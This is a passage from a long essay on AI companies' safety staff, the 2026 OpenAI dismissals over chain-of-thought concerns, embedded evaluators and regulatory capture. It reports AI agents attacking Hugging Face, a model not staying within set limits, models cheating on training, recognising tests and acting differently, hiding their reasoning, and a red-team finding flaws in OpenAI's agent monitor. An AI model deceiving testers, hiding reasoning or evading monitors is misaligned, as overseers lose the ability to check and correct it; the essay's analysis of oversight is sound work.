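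In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both men left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share, but only OpenAI had the records to check this.

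Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of its safety culture, and soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder, took over responsibility for safety and left for Anthropic that August. According to *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, he said lack of support was not his reason for leaving and OpenAI's leaders wanted to invest in the work. A resignation by itself is therefore poor evidence of how a company treats its safety staff, even when the person resigning led them.

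Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, changed leaders twice in less than a year. The company said it had reorganised its safety work under a single committee with a rotating head. The new arrangement may have been sensible, but it would also have disrupted the kind of working relationships that ethics staff told Ali and colleagues they depended on.

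In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who did not sign, expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former staff from their agreements.

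These terms gave former employees a financial reason to stay silent, so the fact that few had criticised OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they were content. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that the terms did not deter everyone. The episode also suggests checking employees' contracts before using the number of complaints to judge whether they are free to speak.

### The letter, a resignation and a shelved model

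In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, who counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at the companies building the most advanced models.

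The letter is the clearest evidence that many employees will challenge their industry in public. Signing together made it safer for each of them, because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of its own researchers. However, the letter asked governments to act, so signers did not have to accuse their own managers. We also don't know why the other 90% or so did not sign. They may have disagreed, been afraid, or never got round to it.

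Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, made a costlier protest in September when he resigned with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been there for four months and that staff must stay for six before any shares vest, so he could say he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning covered the whole industry, so it is hard to see how it would have made him money.

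Coxon's case shows that unvested shares do not keep every employee from leaving. It is weaker evidence about employees who have stayed for years, since he had had little time to form friendships or become attached to the company. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked in the industry for years and had presumably already received their shares. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would have to if the race continued.

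His departure left one fewer critic inside Anthropic, as Hirschman would have pointed out. But his resignation post had more than 115 million views, and he continued his campaign from outside. In November, on the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, he joined more than 100 protesters at its headquarters.

Objections inside a company can also work without anyone resigning. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a release it could have sold, which is good evidence that unwelcome test results still reached people who could act on them. The decision does not clearly show that safety staff challenged the company, because managers may have decided as soon as they saw the results. After the attack on Hugging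 Face, managers also had their own commercial and legal reasons to avoid another incident.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, on 1 October. All three had been arguing about how much of a model's reasoning people should be able to see.

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve it. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, staff at some AI companies spent part of the summer discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to pursue designs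 that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and said internally that he was worried the investigators would not get enough access.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

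| | OpenAI's account | The employees' account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| Signal | It had not approved the app, though this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Outside contacts | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
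| An executive's email | It had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove the access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Safety concerns | It does not dismiss people for raising them | Korbak believes that he lost his job for raising them |

Some facts support OpenAI. Before the dismissals, Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had tolerated this, and had chosen Korbak to work with the investigators. It was also investigating a real leak, which involved a kind of information that other companies protect too. Anthropic's recent agreement with METR, for example, tells employees to share information with the evaluator, except information about model architectures.

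OpenAI has not backed up its most serious charge, however. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not say what it was. Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have had legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. He also compares the case to that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He did at least say that OpenAI had told him exactly which action he was fired for.

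Even Balesni has not ruled out an innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished dissent or clumsily enforced its rules against people who happened to dissent.

Whatever the motive for the dismissals, employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will be cautious, and may decide not to tell an evaluator something that OpenAI would have let them say. CNBC reports that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. This is second-hand testimony from one side of a dispute. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the dismissals. They may be afraid, or they may not know what happened.

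The case also shows how confidentiality can block warnings about a model's design. An employee can describe an agent's misbehaviour without revealing much about how OpenAI built it. But the three researchers were worried about the design itself, and nobody can fully explain how a design hides a model's reasoning without describing that design.

### Anthropic's culture as it grew

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company's seven founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Starting a competitor may have addressed their concerns better than staying would have, but their departure also left OpenAI with fewer people who shared those concerns.

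Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre of its systems.

Growth could produce such a change without anyone changing their views. Suppose 80 of a company's first 100 employees joined mainly because they worried about AI, and so did 10% of the next 4,900. The company would then have 570 worried employees, about seven times as many as before, but their share of the staff would have fallen from 80% to about 11%. Managers would find it easier to ignore the worried employees, although those employees would have more potential allies.

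The five accounts should not settle the matter, because three come from people who left, and people who leave are more likely than those who stay to think a company has lost its way. The arrival of newcomers also doesn't explain every decision that safety advocates dislike. Karnofsky, for example, who led work on the policy that dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause, had worked on AI risk for years before he joined.

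Outside critics are harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". His remark shows how far Anthropic's reputation has fallen among some former allies, but it doesn't show whether its employees still object to decisions they disagree with.

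Anthropic's stock market listing offers a way to test whether owning shares discourages staff from criticising the company. Many of them cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so until then they have a reason to avoid anything that might lower the price. If money has kept some of them quiet, public criticism and resignations over safety should increase once they have sold. If neither increases, those who remain are more likely to be silent because they agree with the company, or because of friendships and belief in its mission, which selling shares would not change.

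### When the employer agrees

The heads of both companies accepted the central idea of the employees' July letter. After Coxon resigned in September, Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed "pacing", the term Wang had coined.

Employees dismissed by OpenAI wrote to its board and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to make sure that people could still monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

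An employer may endorse a challenge from its staff because the staff persuaded it. Employees called for pacing in July and their chief executives were calling for it by September, as we would expect if the staff had persuaded them. But the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators' report on it and the attention Coxon attracted could also have persuaded them, and we can't tell from the dates which of these causes was responsible.

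An employer may also endorse a demand because doing so requires little of it. A company can sincerely support a slowdown that governments impose on everybody and continue at full speed until they impose it. Endorsement can weaken the challenge, because employees who want to go further have to argue with managers who say they already agree. Ball, whose colleagues always listened to him, was in a similar position.

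The employees' next actions are therefore better evidence than the company's statements. Suppose 100 employees ask for a legal limit on the computing power that any company may use to train a model, and their chief executive agrees. They are still challenging their employer if they then ask it to apply that limit to its own next model before any law requires it, a request it may well refuse. If they treat the matter as settled, the chief executive's agreement has ended their challenge, whether or not that was the intention.

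Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's reply to the dismissed researchers reveals little, because the company would have expressed strong support for their proposals whether or not it meant it. Wang responded, "Let's see how that pans out."

In their letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. To do so, the company would have to write rules that limited its freedom to decide afterwards that somebody had said too much. The next employee it accused of talking to an evaluator could hold it to those rules.

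## Whether evaluators can work inside companies and stay independent

An evaluator that tests an AI model from outside sees only how the model behaves during the tests. Suppose a model learns to cheat on its training exercises, and engineers then train it until their own tests no longer catch the cheating. An outside evaluator who later receives the model may find nothing wrong. Evaluators embedded in the company could read the training records, ask the engineers what they changed, and look at what the model does when the company's own staff use it, but only as long as the company gives them access.

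Apollo Research (2026) bases its case for deeper access on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and adjust its behaviour. A model that could deceive people and recognise tests might look harmless to every outside tester and act differently once customers had it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

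Apollo Research argues that an outsider could review a company's secret training records and publish only the conclusion, so the public would get a credible answer and competitors would learn nothing useful. Developers know their own training runs better than any outsider can, but detecting a model that schemes against its developers takes different skills, which one evaluator could use at several companies. Apollo accepts that the arrangement works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry.

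Apollo would get more work if that happened, but its point about tests is still a good one, because more tests of the same kind won't expose a model that recognises them. This is a reason for access, whoever grants it, and a government inspector with a legal right of entry could read the same records. If the company grants access, the evaluator depends on it more than before, for a desk and a login as well as the model. The evaluator's staff also spend every day with the people they are judging, which is how Kwak thought bank regulators had come to sympathise with banks.

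### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, the first evaluator Anthropic let in, is in the top tier, which adds access close to an employee's.

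On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The table marks a term "unclear" where the companies' and evaluators' statements and the press reports cited here do not establish what it is.

| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | Publication | Other business with the company | Length |
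|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Free use of models | Unclear |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Announced as "comparable to an employee's", more limited by October | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Accenture helps clients use AI, including Claude | Unclear, though both plan investment over five years |
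| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Unclear | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | Earlier joint research | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | METR | Unclear | Free use of models | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce, with computing paid for by OpenAI | Editorial control, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Unclear | Six weeks |
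| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Will publish some findings | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Unclear |

It is also unclear, for all six, who could end the arrangement early and how much notice they would have to give. If a company can end it the day after reading an unwelcome draft, the evaluator has a reason to be cautious, even with a publication clause.

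METR has the strongest position of the six evaluators at Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. METR withholds the team's work even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the colleagues best placed to notice a softened finding from seeing the evidence behind it.

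METR seems to have won some of these terms by bargaining. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. It also reports, citing one unnamed person, that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. That change would fit Emerson's account of power, because a month earlier Amodei had publicly promised to embed evaluators, and the promise would have looked empty if a well-known evaluator had withdrawn from the talks.

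### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilots

When Amodei made that promise on 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared the November agreements with that pledge. He praised the choice of evaluators and the questions they would study, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the agreements. But he concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its duties under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI was retreating from it, but hoped that the pilots would lead to fuller access.

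Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees with him about the access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as privileged but "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce gains nothing by playing down its own project, so this is better evidence than a critic's opinion.

The clearest shortfall is in assessors' contact with OpenAI staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that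 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish what employees tell it, which is the kind of evidence evaluators go inside a company to get.

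Apollo Research negotiated two useful protections. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this second right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce has a similar right and will also report which further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

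The weakest term in Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI covers models that OpenAI uses internally and has not released. Transluce's staff will examine at least one of these models but cannot publish any results about it. Embedding evaluators is meant to reveal what happens before release, so this restriction denies the public much of the benefit. The complete findings will go to a body with authority, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that board has almost the same members as the company's.

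OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine objects that no independent investigation would let the company decide so much of what the assessors examine. That describes the scope fairly, but an evaluator can still reach a harsh conclusion about a narrow question.

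### METR's ties, staff and authority

SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* questions whether METR can effectively check the company, given its ties to Anthropic, its staffing and its authority. METR has the best terms of any embedded evaluator, so if its critics are right, the others are probably in a worse position.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One of the older links is through the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of the body that appoints part of Anthropic's board, and left that post in 2024. METR also helped invent the kind of safety policy Anthropic adopted in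 2023, so when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it is partly judging how well its own idea works.

That intellectual stake seems more important than the friendships, which are common throughout the field. METR might go easy on a company that adopted its idea, or be especially annoyed by one that applied it badly.

The doubts about staffing are easier to support. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR had this problem during its six days at OpenAI, when its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had worse judgement than human researchers.

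METR has no authority to delay a model or make a company answer its questions. It was open about this when its work was informal pilots, and wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its new terms add a right to publish, which matters only if somebody acts on what it publishes.

METR's record of criticising AI companies is the best reply to the charge that its ties to them have softened it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic had supplied non-public material for the review. METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

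METR (2026) published two versions of this review online because Anthropic planned to change its report, and added an appendix on how it had worked and how the versions differed. Anyone can therefore compare the draft with the final text, which is seldom possible for researchers who want to know whether a company persuaded an evaluator to drop a claim.

The review still has limits as evidence. Finding an argument inadequate is milder than finding a model dangerous. METR also published the review in May 2026, three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the review covered, so it was too late to delay the release.

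METR has criticised OpenAI's safeguards too. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI could fix those and probably wanted to know about them, but a company has much less reason to welcome a finding that it should stop a training run.

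METR has sometimes worked under poor terms, and it has said so. At the top of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have removed something, but not whether it did. These publications make it unlikely that METR's ties have silenced it, but they can't show how often it softened its wording about companies it needed.

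### The record of bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. As Clubic summarises the reasoning, a bank knows its own risks better than any observer, so regulators put people on its premises to catch dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The history of bank supervision in New York gives mixed support for embedding evaluators.

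In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong in the bank's supervision of other banks before the financial crisis. Beim's report described a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up, looked for consensus and deferred too much to bankers. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would think independently and encouraging them to disagree.

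Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and became one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one recording, examiners discuss a deal in which Goldman would hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander to help it meet a European capital requirement. A manager had called the deal "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman, a colleague worried that the examiners' questions might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future, and suggested telling Goldman that they had not meant the questions as criticism.

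Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her managers thought it had a policy, though a poor one, and pressed her to change her conclusion. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months but denied that her findings were the reason. She sued and lost because the court held that the law she relied on did not protect complaints about advisory guidance, and it did not decide who was right about Goldman.

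Her managers may have honestly disagreed with her about the policy. The conversation about disclosure is better evidence of deference, because the colleague's reason for going easy on Goldman had nothing to do with whether the deal was sound. Examiners worried about Goldman's goodwill even though they had a legal right to the information. Evaluators who are inside an AI company only by invitation have more reason to worry about keeping its goodwill.

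Putting many people inside a company doesn't solve the problem either. In 2012 the New York Fed and another federal regulator had about 110 people inside JPMorgan Chase, according to the *New York Times*, but none in the office where traders were building up positions that lost the bank more than $6 billion. Six evaluators at Anthropic will have to choose even more carefully where to look.

AI evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners because they can disagree with a company publicly, as METR can with Anthropic on its own website. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, so the public learned about the dispute over Goldman only because Segarra had made recordings. The known cases of supervision are also skewed towards failures, because people investigate supervision after it fails and don't commission reports on examiners who quietly talked a bank out of a bad idea.

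### Tripartism and rival watchdogs

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to keep the benefits of close supervision while making capture harder. They considered a regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly. Both do well if the company obeys the rules and the regulator is flexible, because they avoid the expense of constant inspections and court cases. The company does even better if it breaks the rules while the regulator stays flexible. So the regulator should cooperate at first, punish the company if it cheats, and forgive it when it complies again.

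This strategy needs a long relationship and a regulator with discretion, but both give the company time and opportunity to win the regulator over. Once that happens, the regulator doesn't punish the cheating it sees.

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer, which they called tripartism, was to bring in a public interest group as a third party with three rights:

1. It sees all the information that the regulator sees.
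2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It can take the company to court under the same law if the regulator fails to act.

The group can use the information to notice that the regulator has ignored a violation, and the seat to object before the deal is done. The right to sue lets it act even if the regulator won't listen. Victoria, in Australia, had given workers' elected safety representatives similar powers in 1985. They could get information about hazards and formally order an employer to fix one, and an employer who disagreed had to call in a government inspector.

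The company might then capture the third-party watchdog as well. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the best protection was to make the watchdog's role contestable, so that a rival could expose a watchdog that had become lenient and replace it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a rule is worth 100 to a company, winning over the regulator costs 40 in favours, and winning over each watchdog costs another 30. A company that faces one watchdog spends 70 and comes out 30 ahead. If it faces three, all with the same information, it has to spend 130 and would do better to obey the rule.

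Rival groups may also compete by being harsh, and a group that opposes every compromise could wreck agreements that help everyone. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this risk, but thought that groups with real responsibility would often bargain sensibly. Their mainly theoretical argument explains why several watchdogs should be harder to capture than one, but doesn't measure how much harder.

The arrangements at AI companies have only part of this structure. METR gets much of the information at Anthropic and can discuss its findings with the company, but it can't sue Anthropic for ignoring them. Most of these arrangements also include no regulator for METR to watch or support.

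AI companies employ several evaluators, but the companies choose them. An evaluator that wanted to replace METR at Anthropic would have to impress Anthropic, so it might do better by offering easier terms than by exposing METR's mistakes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, which is a good argument for having more evaluators. However, they would be rivals in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense only if someone other than the company chose them.

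### Changing the terms

The simplest remedy is to ban evaluators and their staff from owning shares in the companies they examine, which places little burden on them. Such a ban would not have reduced the deference that Beim described, though, because examiners were already barred from holding shares in the banks they supervised.

An evaluator's other business with the company is harder to deal with. On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they asked that no leading AI company own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator have no other significant business with such companies, and that no payment depend on its findings.

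Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture on the same day. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic describing Accenture's work deploying AI for businesses as useful experience. Some of that work depends directly on Anthropic, since in 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture would probably not meet the letter's second condition. Clubic reports that Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators also include financial independence from the company.

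Financial auditors are a useful precedent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. The letter's third condition is weaker than that ban, because almost nobody would write a contract that pays more for a mild report, and an evaluator that hopes to be hired again has much the same incentive without such a contract.

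Pooled payment, which Anthropic favours in the long term, would stop evaluators competing for companies' favour only if the companies couldn't choose who examines them. In the United States, listed companies pay a compulsory levy for the board that inspects their auditors, and they can't choose its inspectors. A fund for AI evaluators could work in the same way. A second team could also repeat some of the tests, as in the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors.

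Rotating staff limits friendships but also loses knowledge. An evaluation organisation could replace two members of a six-person team each year, so that nobody stayed longer than three years and four members always had experience of the company. Alternating between organisations also makes it possible to tell strict evaluators from weak companies. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, demonstrated this with American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

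Examiners may also want to work for the company later. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A very long ban might drive away the people who know most about large models, since the field is so small.

A guaranteed right to publish limits what a company can do after an evaluator finds something. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, if there is a deadline. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days. An independent party should also rule on disputed redactions. At Anthropic, METR can publicly object to a redaction but can't describe what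 was removed, so readers have to decide whether to trust METR or Anthropic.

The rules on model architecture could be the hardest test of the right to publish, because even an evaluator with excellent publication rights might never see the information it most needed to publish. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning. At Anthropic, METR has no access to architecture details by default, although the company says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

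All these remedies still leave the company free to refuse entry, and even a government body can have this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they worked. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a powerful model and appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

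New York's bank examiners had legal access and still lacked courage, so access can't be enough by itself. But it would remove evaluators' fear that a company will shut them out after a harsh report. If the law also gave several evaluators the same right of entry and let a public body choose among them, a company would gain little by winning over one, because the next could ask for the same records.

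## Whether voluntary concessions weaken the demand for binding rules

Campaigners for a binding rule, such as a legal right of entry for evaluators, have to persuade legislators that companies' promises are not enough. Companies can make this harder through preemption, which means granting part of what campaigners ask for to keep the stronger rule from passing.

### The economics of conceding early

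Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated preemption as a contest between polluting firms and consumers. The firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The consumers then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes money and effort. If they don't, they get only the voluntary cut. The firms know this, so they cut just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

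The idea that voluntary concessions can weaken demand for a law comes from theories of how a firm keeps rivals out of its market. A monopolist might build a spare factory, for example, so that any newcomer would face a price war. Polluters in the model instead deter consumers from campaigning for a law by voluntarily cutting pollution. This leaves less pollution for a law to cut, and eventually too little for a campaign to be worth the effort.

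Suppose a binding rule is worth 100 to its advocates. A campaign for it costs them 30 and succeeds half the time, so campaigning is worth

0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20

Now suppose the company makes a permanent concession worth 40. A successful campaign would then add only 60 to the advocates' gain, bringing it to 100. A half chance of an extra 60 is worth 30, which is what the campaign costs, so they no longer have a reason to campaign. They would still campaign if the concession were smaller, so a company that knew these figures would offer exactly 40.

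The advocates have 40 instead of 20. If the company loses one unit for each unit they gain, it loses 40 for certain, instead of the 50 it could have expected to lose if they had campaigned. Together, the two sides are 30 better off because nobody spent anything on a campaign. Preemption can therefore benefit advocates who give up campaigning.

Accepting a voluntary concession in place of a binding rule may be a worse deal for people who took no part in the campaign than for the advocates. Suppose the rule would have been worth 200 to these people. They could have expected 100 from a campaign with a half chance of success. If the concession gives them 40% of the rule's benefits, they get 80. Unlike the advocates, they don't save the cost of campaigning, because they were never going to pay it.

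The bargain also looks worse if the company can change its mind. Suppose the company offers the concession only if the advocates disband their campaign, but can withdraw it afterwards. The concession is worth 40 to the advocates if it survives, and campaigning is worth 20. If the concession has a 75% chance of surviving, the offer is worth 30, and the advocates should accept. If it has a 40% chance, the offer is worth 16, and they should campaign. Accepting is better than campaigning only if the concession has more than a 50% chance of surviving.

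AI companies usually announce their safety policies without asking advocates to disband, so advocates can welcome a policy and keep campaigning. If the policy has a 75% chance of surviving, standing down has an expected value of 30. Campaigning gives them a 50% chance of the full 100, and if they fail they still have the policy, worth 30 on average. That comes to 65, or 35 after subtracting the campaign's cost of 30. With these payoffs, campaigning has the higher expected value whenever there is any chance that the policy will be withdrawn.

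This assumes that the promise doesn't change the campaign's chance of success. But a promise that looks adequate can reassure legislators and lower that chance, which can do more to prevent a law than giving campaigners what they want. If the chance falls from 50% to 40%, a permanent concession worth only 25 is enough to stop the campaign, because the advocates would then have a 40% chance of gaining another 75, which is again worth 30.

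*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later model that adds boycotts and follows the contest over time. In this model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A three-year delay may matter little for a packaging rule, but delay matters a great deal when a rule is meant to prevent an irreversible accident.

Maxwell and colleagues also examined American data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that the threat of regulation was increasing, and found that it led firms to reduce their releases. This supports the first half of the argument, that firms concede more when they fear a law. It is weaker evidence that the reductions stopped any law from passing. Membership is also an indirect measure of the threat, since it may grow where attitudes to pollution are changing for other reasons, and those attitudes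 could influence firms through customers or employees.

### How voters, activists and officials respond

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped the researchers reach activists.

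Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is understandable, because a law is most obviously useful against firms that refuse to join.

The result for activists is perhaps the most surprising, because members of a conservation group have more reason to be suspicious of an industry's promises than voters, who may know little about its record. Like the advocates in the example, the activists may have judged that there was less left to win, so their response doesn't mean that anyone had co-opted them.

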